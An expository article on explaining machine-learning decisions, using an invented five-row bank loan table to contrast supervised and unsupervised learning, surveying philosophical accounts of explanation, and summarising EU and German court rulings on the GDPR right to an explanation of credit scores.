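# Explaining Decisions Made by Machine-Learning Systems, Supervised and Unsupervised

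## What there is to explain in a machine-learning decision

In machine learning, people choose the general form of a rule for turning inputs into outputs, and a computer adjusts the numbers in it until it fits recorded data, so nobody writes out the final rule by hand. The fitted rule is called a *model*. Banks use models to score loan applicants, hospitals use them to flag patients, and factories use them to spot faulty parts. People affected by a model's output often want to know the reasons for it, and the research field of explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) grew out of that demand. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (Górski, 2026) describes XAI as an umbrella term for methods of building AI systems whose workings people can understand.

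As Freiesleben and König (2023) complain in *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!*, the field still lacks a widely accepted definition of explainability. Part of the trouble is that a question such as "Why did the bank refuse this customer?" can have several different answers, all true and relevant. Separating them takes some vocabulary, and a bank's own records are enough to introduce it.

### One table, two uses

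Suppose a bank keeps a table of past borrowers. The five rows below are invented, and a real table would have many thousands.

| Customer | Income (€000 a year) | Card debt (€000) | Missed payments last year | Defaulted (y) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 52 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 48 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 31 | 11 | 2 | 1 |
| D | 29 | 12 | 1 | 0 |
| E | 27 | 10 | 3 | 1 |

Income, card debt and missed payments are *features*, recorded properties of a case that the model takes as input. x stands for all of one customer's features together. The last column, y, is 1 for a customer who defaulted (failed to repay) and 0 for one who repaid.

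*Supervised learning* is learning from examples that each carry the answer the model should predict. Here the *target*, the quantity to predict, is default, and the 1 or 0 in a customer's row is that customer's *label*. Duarte, Seljak and Terao (2025), in *Machine Learning*, set out the procedure for physicists, with electrons and protons in place of borrowers. A loss function measures how far the model's output f(x) lies from the recorded y, and training searches for the f with the smallest average loss. With the squared difference as the loss, and n customers, training minimises

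(1/n) Σ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ))²

A very simple kind of rule splits customers at some number of missed payments and gives one score to those below the split and another to the rest. With a split at one missed payment, the best available scores are 0 and 2/3, and the average error is 0.13. A split at three gives an average error of 0.15, and a split at two gives zero, so training keeps the split at two. A rule can fit these five rows perfectly and still fail on new ones, so developers test a model on rows they held back from training. In a large table, no split would sort everybody correctly, and the lowest average error would come from giving each side the share of its members who defaulted. This is why the output is usually a number between 0 and 1.

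Now cover the last column. *Unsupervised learning* is learning structure (groups, normal ranges, similarity) from examples that carry no answers. One common method, k-means, sorts the customers into a chosen number of groups and minimises

Σ ‖xᵢ − μ₍ᵢ₎‖²

where μ₍ᵢ₎ is the centre, or average member, of the group that holds customer i. The sum adds up the squared distances from each customer to that centre, and no y appears anywhere in it. Lakshmanan (2026), in *Learning in Function Spaces*, puts the two objectives into one mathematical framework and finds the main difference between the two kinds of learning there, in the quantity that training minimises.

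Customer D shows the difference. With two groups, k-means puts A and B together and C, D and E together, for a total of 22. The grouping that matches the repayment record, with D beside A and B, has a total of about 356. D repaid, and the supervised rule puts D among those who repaid, but D's income and debt resemble those of C and E. Neither model has made a mistake. *Supervised and Unsupervised Learning* (Love, 2026) makes the same point with breast X-rays, where groups of similar images might or might not match the presence of tumours.

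Love also argues that the two kinds of learning are ends of a continuum. A learner could treat the default column as one more feature and try to predict every column from the others. The learning is supervised if only errors in the default column count, and unsupervised if errors in all columns count equally. A developer can choose any weighting in between.

*Self-supervised learning* trains a model to predict one part of the data from another, so the correct answers come from the data itself. Language models learn this way when they predict the next word of a text. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) classify it as a branch of unsupervised learning, while Love describes it as a way of turning an unsupervised problem into a supervised one. *Reinforcement learning* uses rewards instead of recorded answers. For example,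 a robot arm tries to grasp objects, and training reinforces the actions that led to a reward.

### From the table to the refusal

When a machine-learning system denies a loan to a new applicant with two missed payments, most of what led to the denial happened before the person applied.

People first decided which data to collect. The bank knows y only for customers it has lent to, so everyone it turned away is missing from the record. Selbst and Barocas (2018) note in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* that traditional credit scorers tend not to pay for the data they would need to make predictions about people on the margins of society. A lender looking for overlooked borrowers might seek out such data.

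People then chose the features. Górski warns that columns that look neutral can carry information about race or gender into the score. Deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers of calculation, is a partial exception. These networks can form their own features from raw data such as images, although people still choose the images.

The next human choice was the target. Selbst and Barocas point out that a lender who wants to avoid losses may predict the likelihood of default, while one who wants profit may predict expected profit per applicant. People who agree on the goal can still define the target differently. *Transparency as design publicity* (Loi, Ferrario and Viganò, 2020) gives the example of an airline that wants to predict which customers it will lose. It could count a customer as lost after a year without revenue, or only after a year without revenue or flights. A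 passenger who flew all year on free promotional tickets would be lost under the first definition but not the second.

An unsupervised model has no target, but people still have to choose a measure of similarity, and that choice can matter as much as the choice of a target. In the k-means sum above, one missed payment counts as much as €1,000 of income because the table lists income in thousands. If the bank decided to count a missed payment as heavily as €25,000 of income, D would move into the group with A and B, even though no customer's record had changed.

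In the small supervised rule, training sets the position of the split and the two scores. In k-means, it sets the group centres and assigns each customer to a group. In a neural network, it repeatedly adjusts a large set of internal numbers in whatever direction lowers the average loss. People make other choices around training, including the form of the rule, the loss function and the treatment of unusual cases. If, in the bank's full table, 58 of every 100 customers with two or more missed payments defaulted, the applicant's score is 0.58.

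A score leads to a decision only once people choose a *threshold*, the score at which an action follows. Selbst and Barocas imagine a lender that automatically rejects anyone whose predicted likelihood of default exceeds 50 percent, and a local credit union that sends everyone between 40 and 60 percent to a loan officer. (They concede that real credit does not usually work this way.) The lender would reject an applicant who scores 0.58, while the credit union would have a loan officer decide. Any threshold involves a trade-off between two errors, because raising it turns away fewer people who would have repaid but lets in more who will not.

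The score may not be the applicant's actual chance of default. Duarte and colleagues describe a common practice of training on equal numbers of both classes, which makes a model overstate the chance of a rare outcome. If half the customers in the training table defaulted but only 5 percent of real applicants do, a score of 0.58 corresponds to a real chance of about 7 percent, assuming that defaulters and repayers otherwise look the same in both populations. The bank can correct the score if it knows both rates. If it refused everyone with an uncorrected score above 0.5, it would turn away many people who were likely to repay.

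Finally, a person, or software following a person's instructions, acts on the model's output. As Selbst and Barocas put it, "Models are not self-executing." In one of their examples, Chicago used a model to list the 400 people most likely to be involved in violent crime in a year. The city sought funding for the project on the premise that it would offer those people more social services, but in the end it only put them under surveillance.

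With unsupervised models, the gap between output and action is wider still. Membership of the group C, D and E implies nothing about what the bank should do. It could offer the group debt advice, lower its card limits or leave it alone. An anomaly score, which measures how far a case lies from what is usual in the data, doesn't imply an action either. An unusual card payment may be fraudulent or made on a honeymoon, and the score leads to a frozen account only because someone set a threshold and chose to freeze accounts that exceed it.

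So it matters whether a question is about the model or about everything around it. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) screened 896 academic papers and reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, and found that many of them did not clearly separate the two. For neural networks, they propose that a model consists of its trained parameters and its architecture (how the calculations using those parameters are arranged), and that a system adds further components, including an interface. The EU's AI Act (as reproduced on the website *AI Act Documents*) also treats models as essential components of AI systems that do not make a system on their own. Courts sometimes have to make this distinction too. In the Chinese AlienChat case, which Sun and colleagues recount, a court convicted the developers of an application over obscene output. It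 attributed the fault to the developers rather than the underlying model because system-level components had caused the model to produce that output.

Explaining a decision about a person requires looking at a still wider unit, because a loan officer's discretion can affect the outcome as much as any software. An *operational system* consists of the model, its data supply, thresholds, rules and staff, and the action the staff take on the model's output.

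### What the applicant might be asking

An explanation's *explanandum* is the thing it explains. According to Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger (2026, *In Terms of Explainability*), it can be a whole system or one aspect of it. They also ask who gives an explanation and who receives it. Freiesleben and König blame much of the confusion in XAI research on work that leaves the explanandum unclear. The applicant's "why?" has at least four possible explananda.

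Someone may ask why the model gave this score. Answering means explaining only the calculation, with the model treated as fixed. Here, two missed payments put the applicant above the split, and the rule gives everyone there 0.58. A person can read the answer directly from a rule this small. For a large neural network, researchers use separate methods, which may attribute parts of the score to particular features or look for a change in the input that would have changed the output.

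Someone may also ask why training produced this model. The five-row rule splits at two missed payments rather than one because customer D missed one payment and repaid. Without that row, a split at one would have done equally well. A person can read the rule and still not know why it splits there. Selbst and Barocas call a model inscrutable if people cannot follow its rules even with full access to them, and nonintuitive if they can follow the rules but cannot make sense of the statistical relationships underneath.

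A third thing to explain is the design of the operational system. The bank predicted default rather than profit, set the threshold at 0.5 and assigned nobody to review borderline cases. Loi and colleagues use the term *design explanation* for an account of what a system is for, how its makers turned that goal into something measurable and how they tested the result. In their hypothetical example, a stadium scans faces at the gate for known terrorists, and the vendor treats admitting one terrorist as no worse than turning away one innocent spectator. That weighting helps explain whom the system stops, and security experts might well object to it.

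The applicant may also be asking for a *justification*, a reason why the refusal was right. Freiesleben and König define explanations as the actual reasons for a decision and justifications as good reasons for it. A bank might describe exactly how it reached the score but have no good reason to treat people that way. It might also have good grounds for a refusal that the model in fact based on some irrelevant detail. Selbst and Barocas add the case of a predatory lender who uses a sound prediction of default to find vulnerable borrowers and charge them more than their risk warrants, a practice anyone can judge without looking at the model.

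These questions are all separate from why the applicant would fail to repay, if they would. Freiesleben and König distinguish the model's prediction from what it predicts, and the causes of the two may have little in common. For example, losing a job can cause both the missed payments and the later default, but employment is not one of the model's inputs.

Different people tend to care about different questions. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) observes that builders of a system want to know whether it works as intended, while a person subject to its decisions may care more about fair treatment or about what to do differently next time. The questions also apply to unsupervised learning. D is in the second group because it is closer to that group's centre. The centres lie where they do because of these five rows. Someone at the bank asked for two groups and chose the scale, and the bank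 needs separate reasons for how it then treats the second group.

Requests about the model also differ in scope. Górski distinguishes *local* explanations, which apply to one case, from *global* ones, which describe how a model works across all cases. For the small rule, it is a global fact that missed payments are the only feature used, and a local fact that two missed payments gave this applicant 0.58. In larger models, a feature with great influence overall may make no difference to a particular person. Freiesleben and König warn that a local explanation reveals little about the rest of the model, and that a developer can manipulate the explanation without changing much of the model's overall behaviour. They also warn that a global summary can hide bad behaviour in the details. For example, a chart of income's average effect on the score might look reasonable while the model marks down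 every applicant from one small town.

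## Rival accounts of what makes something an explanation

Suppose a bank truthfully tells a refused applicant that two missed payments led to a score of 0.58 and that it turns down everyone above 0.5. Most people would call that an explanation, but far fewer would say the same of a printout of every number inside a neural network, even though it would be just as true. Philosophers of science have disagreed since the 1940s about what an explanation has to contain, and writers on explainable AI have adopted most of their answers.

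### Deduction from laws

In 1948 the philosophers Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim proposed that explaining an event means deducing it from general laws and a statement of the particular conditions. Every statement in the deduction has to be true. The bank's small rule fits the pattern:

- Law: the model gives 0.58 to anyone with two or more missed payments.
- Law: the bank refuses anyone who scores above 0.5.
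- Condition: this applicant missed two payments.
- Conclusion: the bank refuses this applicant.

A large neural network has no such short rule, but it does have weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts. In *What is Interpretability?*, Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) argue that a full list of the weights and connections can serve as the laws, and the input values as the conditions. The output follows from the list and the input values, which therefore explain it. In their view, replacing one law with a thousand smaller laws that jointly imply it makes the deduction harder to read, but it is still a deduction. They conclude that no amount of complexity makes something unexplainable, and they make the same claim for three other classical accounts, one that uses statistical laws and two that describe causal processes or mechanisms.

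A well-known counterexample shows that deduction alone is not enough for an explanation. When the sun is at 45 degrees, a 10-metre flagpole casts a 10-metre shadow. The pole's height and the sun's angle explain the shadow's length. The height also follows from the shadow's length and the sun's angle, but the shadow doesn't explain why the pole is 10 metres tall. Likewise, someone who knows the bank's rule and sees a score of 0.58 can deduce that the applicant missed at least two payments, but the score doesn't explain why the applicant missed them. A deduction can also include irrelevant facts. The model gives 0.58 to everyone who wears glasses and has missed two payments, so the score of such an applicant follows from that statement, even though the glasses have no effect on it.

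So a list of weights doesn't explain a refusal merely because the refusal follows from it. Páez, in *Axe the X in XAI*, goes further and denies that the list is an explanation in Hempel's sense. Hempel did not accept a collection of facts about particular things as a law, and a description of a trained network is a collection of facts about individual weights. Páez adds that the effect of one input in a neural network depends on all the others, so nobody can say what a given weight means in terms of income or missed payments. And since training could have produced many different sets of weights that perform equally well, Páez thinks nobody can verify which set produced the output, and so nobody can verify that the list is true.

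The argument about verification looks weak, because a bank can read the weights of its own model from a file. The argument about laws isn't decisive either, because a finite list of weights determines a score for an unlimited number of possible applicants. Páez likens models to laws of nature elsewhere in the same chapter for much the same reason. The weights are hard to interpret, but that affects how well people can understand the list, and Erasmus and colleagues say they make no claim about how good such an explanation is.

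*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) takes a position between the two. It accepts what it calls the "straightforward explanation" of a network, which does not use the concepts the network has learned, as a valid explanation but not a good one. A good explanation should above all be simple, lead to new findings and be hard to vary, meaning that its details cannot change without spoiling the fit. The paper agrees with Páez about laws, since it finds no general laws in the straightforward explanation. Prasetya (2022) accepts that Erasmus and colleagues have a convincing strategy but tries a fifth classical account, on which explaining means bringing many different facts under one pattern of argument, and concludes that neural networks are not explainable in that sense.

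### Dependence under intervention

In 2003, the philosopher James Woodward proposed an account of explanation that avoids the flagpole problem. In his account, an explanation includes a general statement about how changes in one thing go with changes in another. The statement must be at least roughly true and must correctly describe what would happen under some intervention, which is a change to the first thing that doesn't affect the second by any other route. Lengthening the pole lengthens the shadow, but changing the shadow doesn't change the pole. Similarly, if someone at the bank edits the applicant's record from two missed payments to one, the score falls. Overwriting the score doesn't change the record, and taking off the glasses changes neither.

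People do seem to reason like this about physical causes. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2018), a review drawing on more than 250 social science publications, describes an experiment in which Gerstenberg and colleagues tracked participants' eyes as they watched balls collide. They found that participants' eyes traced the path a ball would have taken without the collision.

Several researchers have applied Woodward's account to AI. One of them, Buijsman, still explains outputs by what they depend on, but in *Machine Learning models as Mathematics* he no longer calls that dependence causal. His earlier version, from 2022, emphasized general rules. If a bank says "with €2,000 more income you would have got the loan", the applicant learns something only by guessing a rule that connects income with approval, and the guess may be wrong. Páez cites an experiment by van der Waa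 and colleagues that supports this. Participants who saw only counterfactual cases were no better than those who got no explanation at identifying the decisive factor in a system's advice or predicting its advice in new situations. Participants who were given a rule were better at identifying the factor, but not at predicting the advice.

Buijsman's later argument treats a model as a mathematical function, fitted to data in training, that any number of computers can run. When people ask why a model gave a certain score, they want to know about the function rather than the electrical events in one machine. Strictly speaking, functions don't cause anything, but philosophers already accept some explanations without causes. For instance, a mother fails to share 23 strawberries equally among three children because 23 isn't divisible by 3.

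Without causes, the flagpole problem returns, because an equation doesn't specify which variable explains the other. Software can calculate the smallest change in the input that would produce a desired output, so "if the score had been lower, there would have been fewer missed payments" can be as true as the reverse. Buijsman takes the direction of explanation from the order of the calculation. Any computer running the model must read the input before producing the output, and overwriting the output doesn't change the input. This works, but it relies on causal processes in physical computers.

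It also fails for explanations that don't concern a calculation. Suppose two groups of customers default at different rates, and the bank wants to know why its scores always look unfair by some measure. The explanation is a theorem by Kleinberg and colleagues. Outside a few special cases, either the scores are systematically too high or too low for one of the groups, or the groups' average scores differ among people who repay or among people who default. This explanation involves no sequence of calculation steps, and Buijsman accepts that such explanations need a different source of direction.

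*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) argues the opposite, that researchers can productively look for causal mechanisms inside networks. The disagreement matters little to the applicant, because both sides would change the input, or something inside the model, and see whether the score changes.

### This outcome and not that one

The question "Why did the bank refuse this applicant?" may be incomplete. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen argued in 1980 that a why-question comes with a set of alternatives and an idea of what counts as a relevant answer, both of which depend on who is asking and in what situation. Peter Lipton, also a philosopher, called what happened the fact and the alternative the foil.

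The applicant could have several foils in mind. If the foil is approval, the answer is that the score was above 0.5. If the foil is a conversation with a loan officer, the answer is that the bank assigned nobody to review borderline cases. An applicant who asks why a neighbour with the same income and debt got a loan should hear that the neighbour missed only one payment. An applicant who got a loan from the same bank last year may need to know that they have missed a second payment since then.

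An answer to a contrastive question has to cite something that differs between the fact and the foil. Miller illustrates this with the question of why Elizabeth opened the door. "Because she was hot" is a good answer if the alternative was leaving the door closed, but a poor one if the alternative was turning on the air conditioning, which the heat would explain equally well. Lipton argued that contrastive questions are generally easier to answer than plain ones, because the answer can leave out every cause that the fact and the foil share.

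One can also answer contrastive questions about a grouping made without labels. Customer D in the bank's table is in the second group rather than the first because D's squared distance is 2 from the second centre and 506 from the first. With the centres fixed, an income above €41,000 would have put D in the first group. Rerunning k-means on the changed table would also move the centres, but it would barely change this threshold. These distances do not show whether the two groups correspond to anything outside the table.

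Miller concludes from the social science that people's explanations are contrastive, meaning that they address why one thing happened rather than another. People also pick out one or two causes from many, and fit an explanation to what they think the listener already believes. Miller further concludes that statistics satisfy people less than causes do. If this is right, an applicant who hears that 58 of every 100 customers with the same record defaulted will probably want to know why missed payments go with default. That is a question about borrowers, and the model may not contain the answer. Miller also thinks that showing someone a chain of causes is not enough to explain something, because a layperson may be unable to interpret the chain. Most of the evidence concerns how people explain things to one another, so it is a better guide to what applicants will find natural than to what an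 explanation is.

Van Bouwel and Weber, whom Miller discusses, hold that not every why-question has a foil. They say people often ask plain questions out of curiosity and want the whole chain of events. Even when there is a foil, the questioner may not state it, and a bank that guesses it wrong will give an explanation that doesn't answer the question.

A more serious complaint is that if relevance depends on the questioner, almost anything could count as an explanation. In *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Páez rejects van Fraassen's theory as lacking any objectivity. A defender can reply that the applicant's interests determine which question the bank should answer, but whether the answer is true depends on the model. This reply works only if an explanation must also be true, which isn't always required. Miller observes that when the aim is to win a person's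 trust, a convincing but less likely explanation might sometimes be better than the true cause, though an applicant who wants to know what happened would have good reason to object.

### Understanding without strict truth

Páez proposes that XAI should start from the purpose of explanations, which is understanding. A person who understands a system can use that knowledge to say what would happen in other circumstances, for example, or to bring about a different result. Knowing a cause is not enough for this, since someone may know that greenhouse gases warm the earth and still have no idea what would happen to temperatures if all human activity stopped. Similarly, an applicant may be able to repeat "missed payments" but not know whether paying off the card would help.

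On this view, an aid to understanding doesn't have to be strictly true. A subway map helps passengers find their way by distorting the distances between stations and the course of the tunnels, but it must still show the right lines, stations and intersections. Páez calls such simplifications "true enough", a phrase he borrows from the philosopher Catherine Elgin, and applies the idea to surrogate models, simple models that imitate a complicated one. A surrogate cannot be perfectly accurate. In a passage Páez quotes, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin points out that an explanation that matched the original model completely would be the same as the original, so there would be no need for both.

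Suppose the bank switches to a neural network and tells applicants that it refuses people with two or more missed payments, a rule that agrees with the network in 95 of every 100 cases. Most applicants could use this rule to plan their next application. The other five in every 100 would get a false explanation for their refusal that would probably sound reasonable to them.

Páez thinks a surrogate model should be as faithful to the original as possible and understandable to its users, with its limits fully disclosed. He also favours testing people's understanding by what they can do, a test that a comforting story with no connection to the model would fail. In a study of this kind by Alqaraawi and colleagues, maps that highlighted the influential parts of an image gave participants very little help in predicting a network's output for new images.

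But some misleading stories would pass. Suppose the network relies on applicants' postcodes, and people in the postcodes it marks down have usually missed two or more payments. The missed-payments rule would then predict the network's decisions well while hiding the reason for them. Two examples that Páez discusses help to separate acceptable inaccuracies from misleading ones. An engineer can understand why a bridge collapsed by using Newton's physics, which is strictly false. Someone who blames vandals for a house fire caused by faulty wiring does not understand why the house burned down. A surrogate that rounds off the effect of missed payments is like Newton's physics, and one that substitutes missed payments for postcodes is like the story about the vandals. Counting correct predictions won't always distinguish the two surrogates, so someone has to apply Woodward's test by changing only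 the postcode and seeing what the network does.

### Explanations that justify

An applicant who wants to know whether a refusal was fair may have little use for a description of how the model works internally. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute, summarizing the paper *Against Interpretability*, relays a comparison to asking someone why they gave a certain answer and being told how their neurons fired.

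In *Explaining machine learning decisions*, Zerilli bases a theory on how people explain their own decisions. When a city council bans tall buildings, it says that it believes they would spoil nearby recreational facilities and that it wants to protect those facilities. The public can judge the decision from that, without scans of the members' brains. Zerilli sees no reason, in the ordinary case, to demand more of a machine that does an official's job, particularly since human brains are at least as hard to understand as neural networks.

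The idea comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who pointed out that the easiest way to predict a chess computer is to treat it as a player who knows the rules and wants to win. A network trained on past offenders acquires generalisations that function like beliefs, for instance that anyone over 21 whose offence rates above 8 on a scale of 10 is high-risk, though Zerilli doesn't say that machines literally have beliefs. Zerilli thinks an explanation of this form is often good enough for judging a decision, even if it is highly idealised, provided people can use it to predict the system's outputs well above chance. A prisoner who learned that a tool linked Hispanic heritage with criminality would know enough to challenge its score. Such an explanation lets people assess a decision but doesn't show that the decision was right.

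The postcode example is a problem for this argument too. Zerilli cites Dressel and Farid's finding that a person's age and number of previous convictions were enough to predict the output of a risk tool that used 137 variables. A short description can therefore track a complicated tool, but the other variables may still have caused harm in some cases, and one of them might be unlawful. Zerilli allows that some cases call for a deeper explanation.

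People may also know exactly which generalisation a system uses and still be unable to judge it. Selbst and Barocas call this problem nonintuitiveness, as opposed to inscrutability. A model is easier to follow if it has few inputs and if its output changes steadily with each of them, always in the same direction and without sudden jumps. A simpler description can help people follow an inscrutable model, but it doesn't help them judge a nonintuitive rule. Suppose the bank's model marks down people who fill in the form entirely in capital letters, because in the past such people defaulted more often. That rule is easy to apply, but hardly anyone could say whether it was a sound reason to refuse a loan.

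According to Selbst and Barocas, people normally judge a rule by intuition once it has been described to them, without noticing that they are doing so. Intuition works for rules that are obviously sensible or outrageous, but it is little use for real patterns that nobody would have thought of, and machine learning is most valuable when it finds those. They argue that requiring models to rely on causes wouldn't solve the problem, because the causes of human behaviour can be just as strange as the correlations. They also think that credit and data protection law deals almost entirely with inscrutability. They suggest that developers document how they built a model, including the options they rejected and the constraints they worked under, so that others can judge whether they took enough care.

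From that, the applicant would learn something about the bank's conduct, but not whether the rule about capital letters is acceptable, since a careful developer can still make a bad choice.

### Explanations from design

Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Reasons, Values, Stakeholders*, includes the choices behind a model in the explanation itself. In the paper's example, a company rejects Nora, a competent job candidate, on an algorithm's recommendation. Most XAI methods would look for the features in Nora's CV that affected the recommendation. Kasirzadeh divides these feature-based explanations into three kinds and adds three kinds of design explanation. A loan applicant could also ask for any of the six.

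| Kind of explanation | What it could tell the bank's applicant |
|---|---|
| Feature-based: correlational | Across applicants, more missed payments go with higher scores. |
| Feature-based: causal or counterfactual | One missed payment instead of two would have put the applicant below the split. |
| Feature-based: example-based | Someone with nearly the same record but one missed payment got a loan. |
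| Design: mathematical | Training kept the split that gave the smallest average squared error. |
| Design: representational | The bank described applicants by income, card debt and missed payments, and left out job losses. |
| Design: training data | The table covers only people to whom the bank had already lent money. |

Kasirzadeh argues that the design has to come first, since nobody can ask which features mattered until someone has chosen the features, the data and the learning method. One of Kasirzadeh's examples is the crash of Lion Air Flight 610, which killed all 189 people on board. The Boeing 737 Max's software pushed the nose down because of a faulty sensor reading, and a single faulty reading could do so much damage because the design relied so heavily on one sensor.

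Design explanations also expose choices that people may want to dispute. Suppose Nora has overcome extremely difficult circumstances, society thinks this should count in hiring, and none of the recorded features captures it. A list of the features that lowered Nora's score could be accurate without revealing the omission. Kasirzadeh also considers the case where the true explanation is that Nora is a woman. This would still be a bad explanation, because the system should not have used gender.

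One difficulty is that the design, including the bank's choice of features, applied equally to the applicant and to the neighbour who got a loan, so it can't explain why the bank treated them differently. Kasirzadeh answers that the six kinds are partial explanations that complement one another. They can do so by addressing different foils, in Lipton's sense. The missed payment explains why the bank refused this applicant and not the neighbour, and the design explains why it refuses people with this record when another lender might not.

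Kasirzadeh perhaps counts too many design choices as explanations of an outcome. A different loss function or threshold could have changed the result, but often it would not have. Raising the bank's threshold from 0.5 to 0.6 would have got this applicant approved, but raising it to 0.55 would have made no difference. The bank would have to change each choice and run the system again to find out which ones mattered to a particular refusal.

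### One account or several

Erasmus and colleagues think existing theories of explanation already cover neural networks and see no need for a special concept. Páez doubts that anyone will find a definition that fits everything XAI researchers call an explanation, and would accept many methods as long as they help people understand. *Evaluating Explanations* lets researchers with different aims favour different virtues, but treats simplicity and a few others as necessary for any good explanation.

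If one account had to serve every purpose, dependence under intervention would be the best candidate. It handles the cases of the flagpole and the applicant's glasses, and it can supply the difference between a fact and its foil. Páez's tests of understanding rely on it, since they ask people what would happen if something changed. But it doesn't cover the fairness theorem, which doesn't describe anything the bank could intervene on. And knowing exactly how capital letters affect the score wouldn't help the bank decide whether it should use them.

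Accepting several accounts also has a drawback. A bank that may choose among them can answer a question about its threshold with true statements about missed payments. Kasirzadeh would allow less of this in decisions with serious consequences, where people may need design explanations as well as feature-based ones, but would require much less from a program that sorts photographs of dogs by breed for fun.

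## What courts require when a credit score leads to a refusal

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's law on personal data, gives people a right to information about automated decisions that seriously affect them. A lender in the EU therefore may not choose whichever true statement suits it best. Courts have had to decide how much a company must tell people, and the main rulings came from cases about credit scores in Austria and Germany.

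### A refusal over ten euros a month

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer, called CK in the court papers. It relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which had rated her creditworthiness too low. CK turned to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her meaningful information about the logic of the assessment. The company went to court, arguing that a trade secret meant it did not have to tell her more than it already had.

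After the refusal, Dun & Bradstreet sent CK a score and said that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a Vienna court later noticed that this information contradicted the refusal, because it suggested that her credit standing was very good, while her actual profile showed her as unable to pay €10 a month.

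In October 2019 an Austrian federal court found that the company had infringed the GDPR, and that ruling became final. The city of Vienna was responsible for enforcing it but refused, saying that Dun & Bradstreet had done enough, although the company had told CK nothing new since the ruling. CK challenged the refusal before the Vienna Administrative Court, which appointed an expert to work out what the company would have to disclose.

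The expert's list included the personal data behind each factor (such as date of birth, address and sex), the mathematical formula, the value CK received for each factor, and the intervals within which different data receive the same value. To let CK check these, the company would also have to list the scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers. The Vienna court thought that nobody could verify the company's account without this information, and asked the Court of Justice whether the GDPR required the company to disclose it.

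### What the Court of Justice held

Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decision-making, and to information about its significance and likely consequences for them. On 27 February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union held that this gives them "a genuine right to an explanation" of both how the mechanism works and the result it gave. The Court derived this mainly from the purpose of the right. Article 22 usually lets people express a view on a fully automated decision and contest it, which is hard to do without understanding the reasons for it.

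The company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data so that the person can understand which data it used, even if the calculation is complicated. But the Court also held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, since neither is concise and intelligible. A company therefore cannot meet its duty under EU law merely by handing over a full list of a network's weights, whether or not that list counts as an explanation in Hempel's sense.

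The Court also suggested that, in a case like CK's, the national court could find it enough to explain how far a change in the personal data would have led to a different result. This is a *counterfactual explanation*, a statement of which change in the input would have changed the output.

The suggestion does not fit well with the rest of the ruling. A single counterfactual doesn't describe a procedure and, as Buijsman objected, it leaves the applicant to guess the rule behind it. But the Court referred to the "extent" to which a variation would matter, so a company might need to give several counterfactuals. These can be useful even when they concern something the applicant cannot change. For example, someone who learned that a different date of birth would have led to approval would have a reason to contest the decision.

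The Court also held that CK was entitled to see the profile that Dun & Bradstreet had actually produced, because it was personal data about her. The company had to explain any difference between the result in that profile and the one it had sent her.

Austrian law generally denied people access to their data if this would reveal a business secret. The Court held that the GDPR rules out such a blanket exception. A company that believes part of the information contains trade secrets or other people's data must give that part to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person requesting access may see.

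The law calls for an explanation that is both short and *faithful*, meaning that it matches how the model produced its output. But a person who receives a short explanation usually can't tell whether it is faithful. CK had grounds for suspicion only because the company's explanation so plainly contradicted the refusal. If the company had sent a false but plausible explanation of a low score, she would probably have needed an official with access to the calculation to find the error.

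### When the score is the decision

Germany's best-known credit bureau, SCHUFA, holds data on around 68 million people, nearly the whole adult population, according to *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a report by the federation of German consumer organisations (vzbv). SCHUFA estimates how likely people are to pay by comparing each person's data with those of groups whose data looked similar in the past. It then passes the resulting scores to banks, shops and phone companies.

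For years, people who were turned down could not find out why from either the bank or the credit bureau. Hubrig (2026) describes in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* how the bank would point to SCHUFA, and SCHUFA would reply that it only supplied a probability and the bank made the decision. In December 2023, in an earlier case about SCHUFA, the Court of Justice held that if a company relies decisively on a score when it decides on a contract, producing the score is already an automated decision under Article 22. The credit bureau must then provide the explanation.

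Although a score alone does not determine the outcome, the Court's reading has a practical advantage because the bureau knows how it calculated the score and the bank may not. The reading also changes what gets explained, because a customer who asks the bureau about a refusal will learn about the score but may not learn the bank's threshold or why the bank gave the score so much weight.

The ruling left customers having to prove what a bank's staff or software relied on, which is hard to do from outside the bank. Germany's Federal Court of Justice took up this problem on 21 October 2026 in four cases, I ZR 227/25 to I ZR 230/25. Rijo (2026) reports in *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court* that the legal reasoning is almost identical in all four, and that they differ mainly in the letters SCHUFA had sent and the banks that had asked for scores.

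*Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score*, by the lawyer Pfitzer (2026), describes the leading case. In October 2023 SCHUFA sent a man a table of every score it had passed on about him in the previous twelve months. For each score, the table gave a rating level, a probability that he would meet his obligations, and marks for groups of data such as past payment problems, credit activity and the length of his credit history. The probabilities sent to a single bank ranged from 2.13 to 22.43 percent, and the letter did not explain why. It also gave a "base score" of 20.22 percent.

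A court in Chemnitz rejected his request for an explanation of the calculation. On appeal, the Higher Regional Court in Dresden ordered SCHUFA to disclose, among other things, how it weighted the criteria that most influenced his score, but not the algorithm itself. SCHUFA appealed, and the Federal Court of Justice set aside the orders against it in all four cases and sent the cases back to Dresden.

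SCHUFA won because the Dresden court had thought it irrelevant whether the scores had actually harmed anyone, while the federal judges held that the right to an explanation of the calculation depends on this. A score significantly affects a person only if a third party relies on it decisively when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. SCHUFA says that it calculates the base score only for the person's own information and doesn't pass it on. If the Dresden court finds this true, the man will have no right under the GDPR to an explanation of that score.

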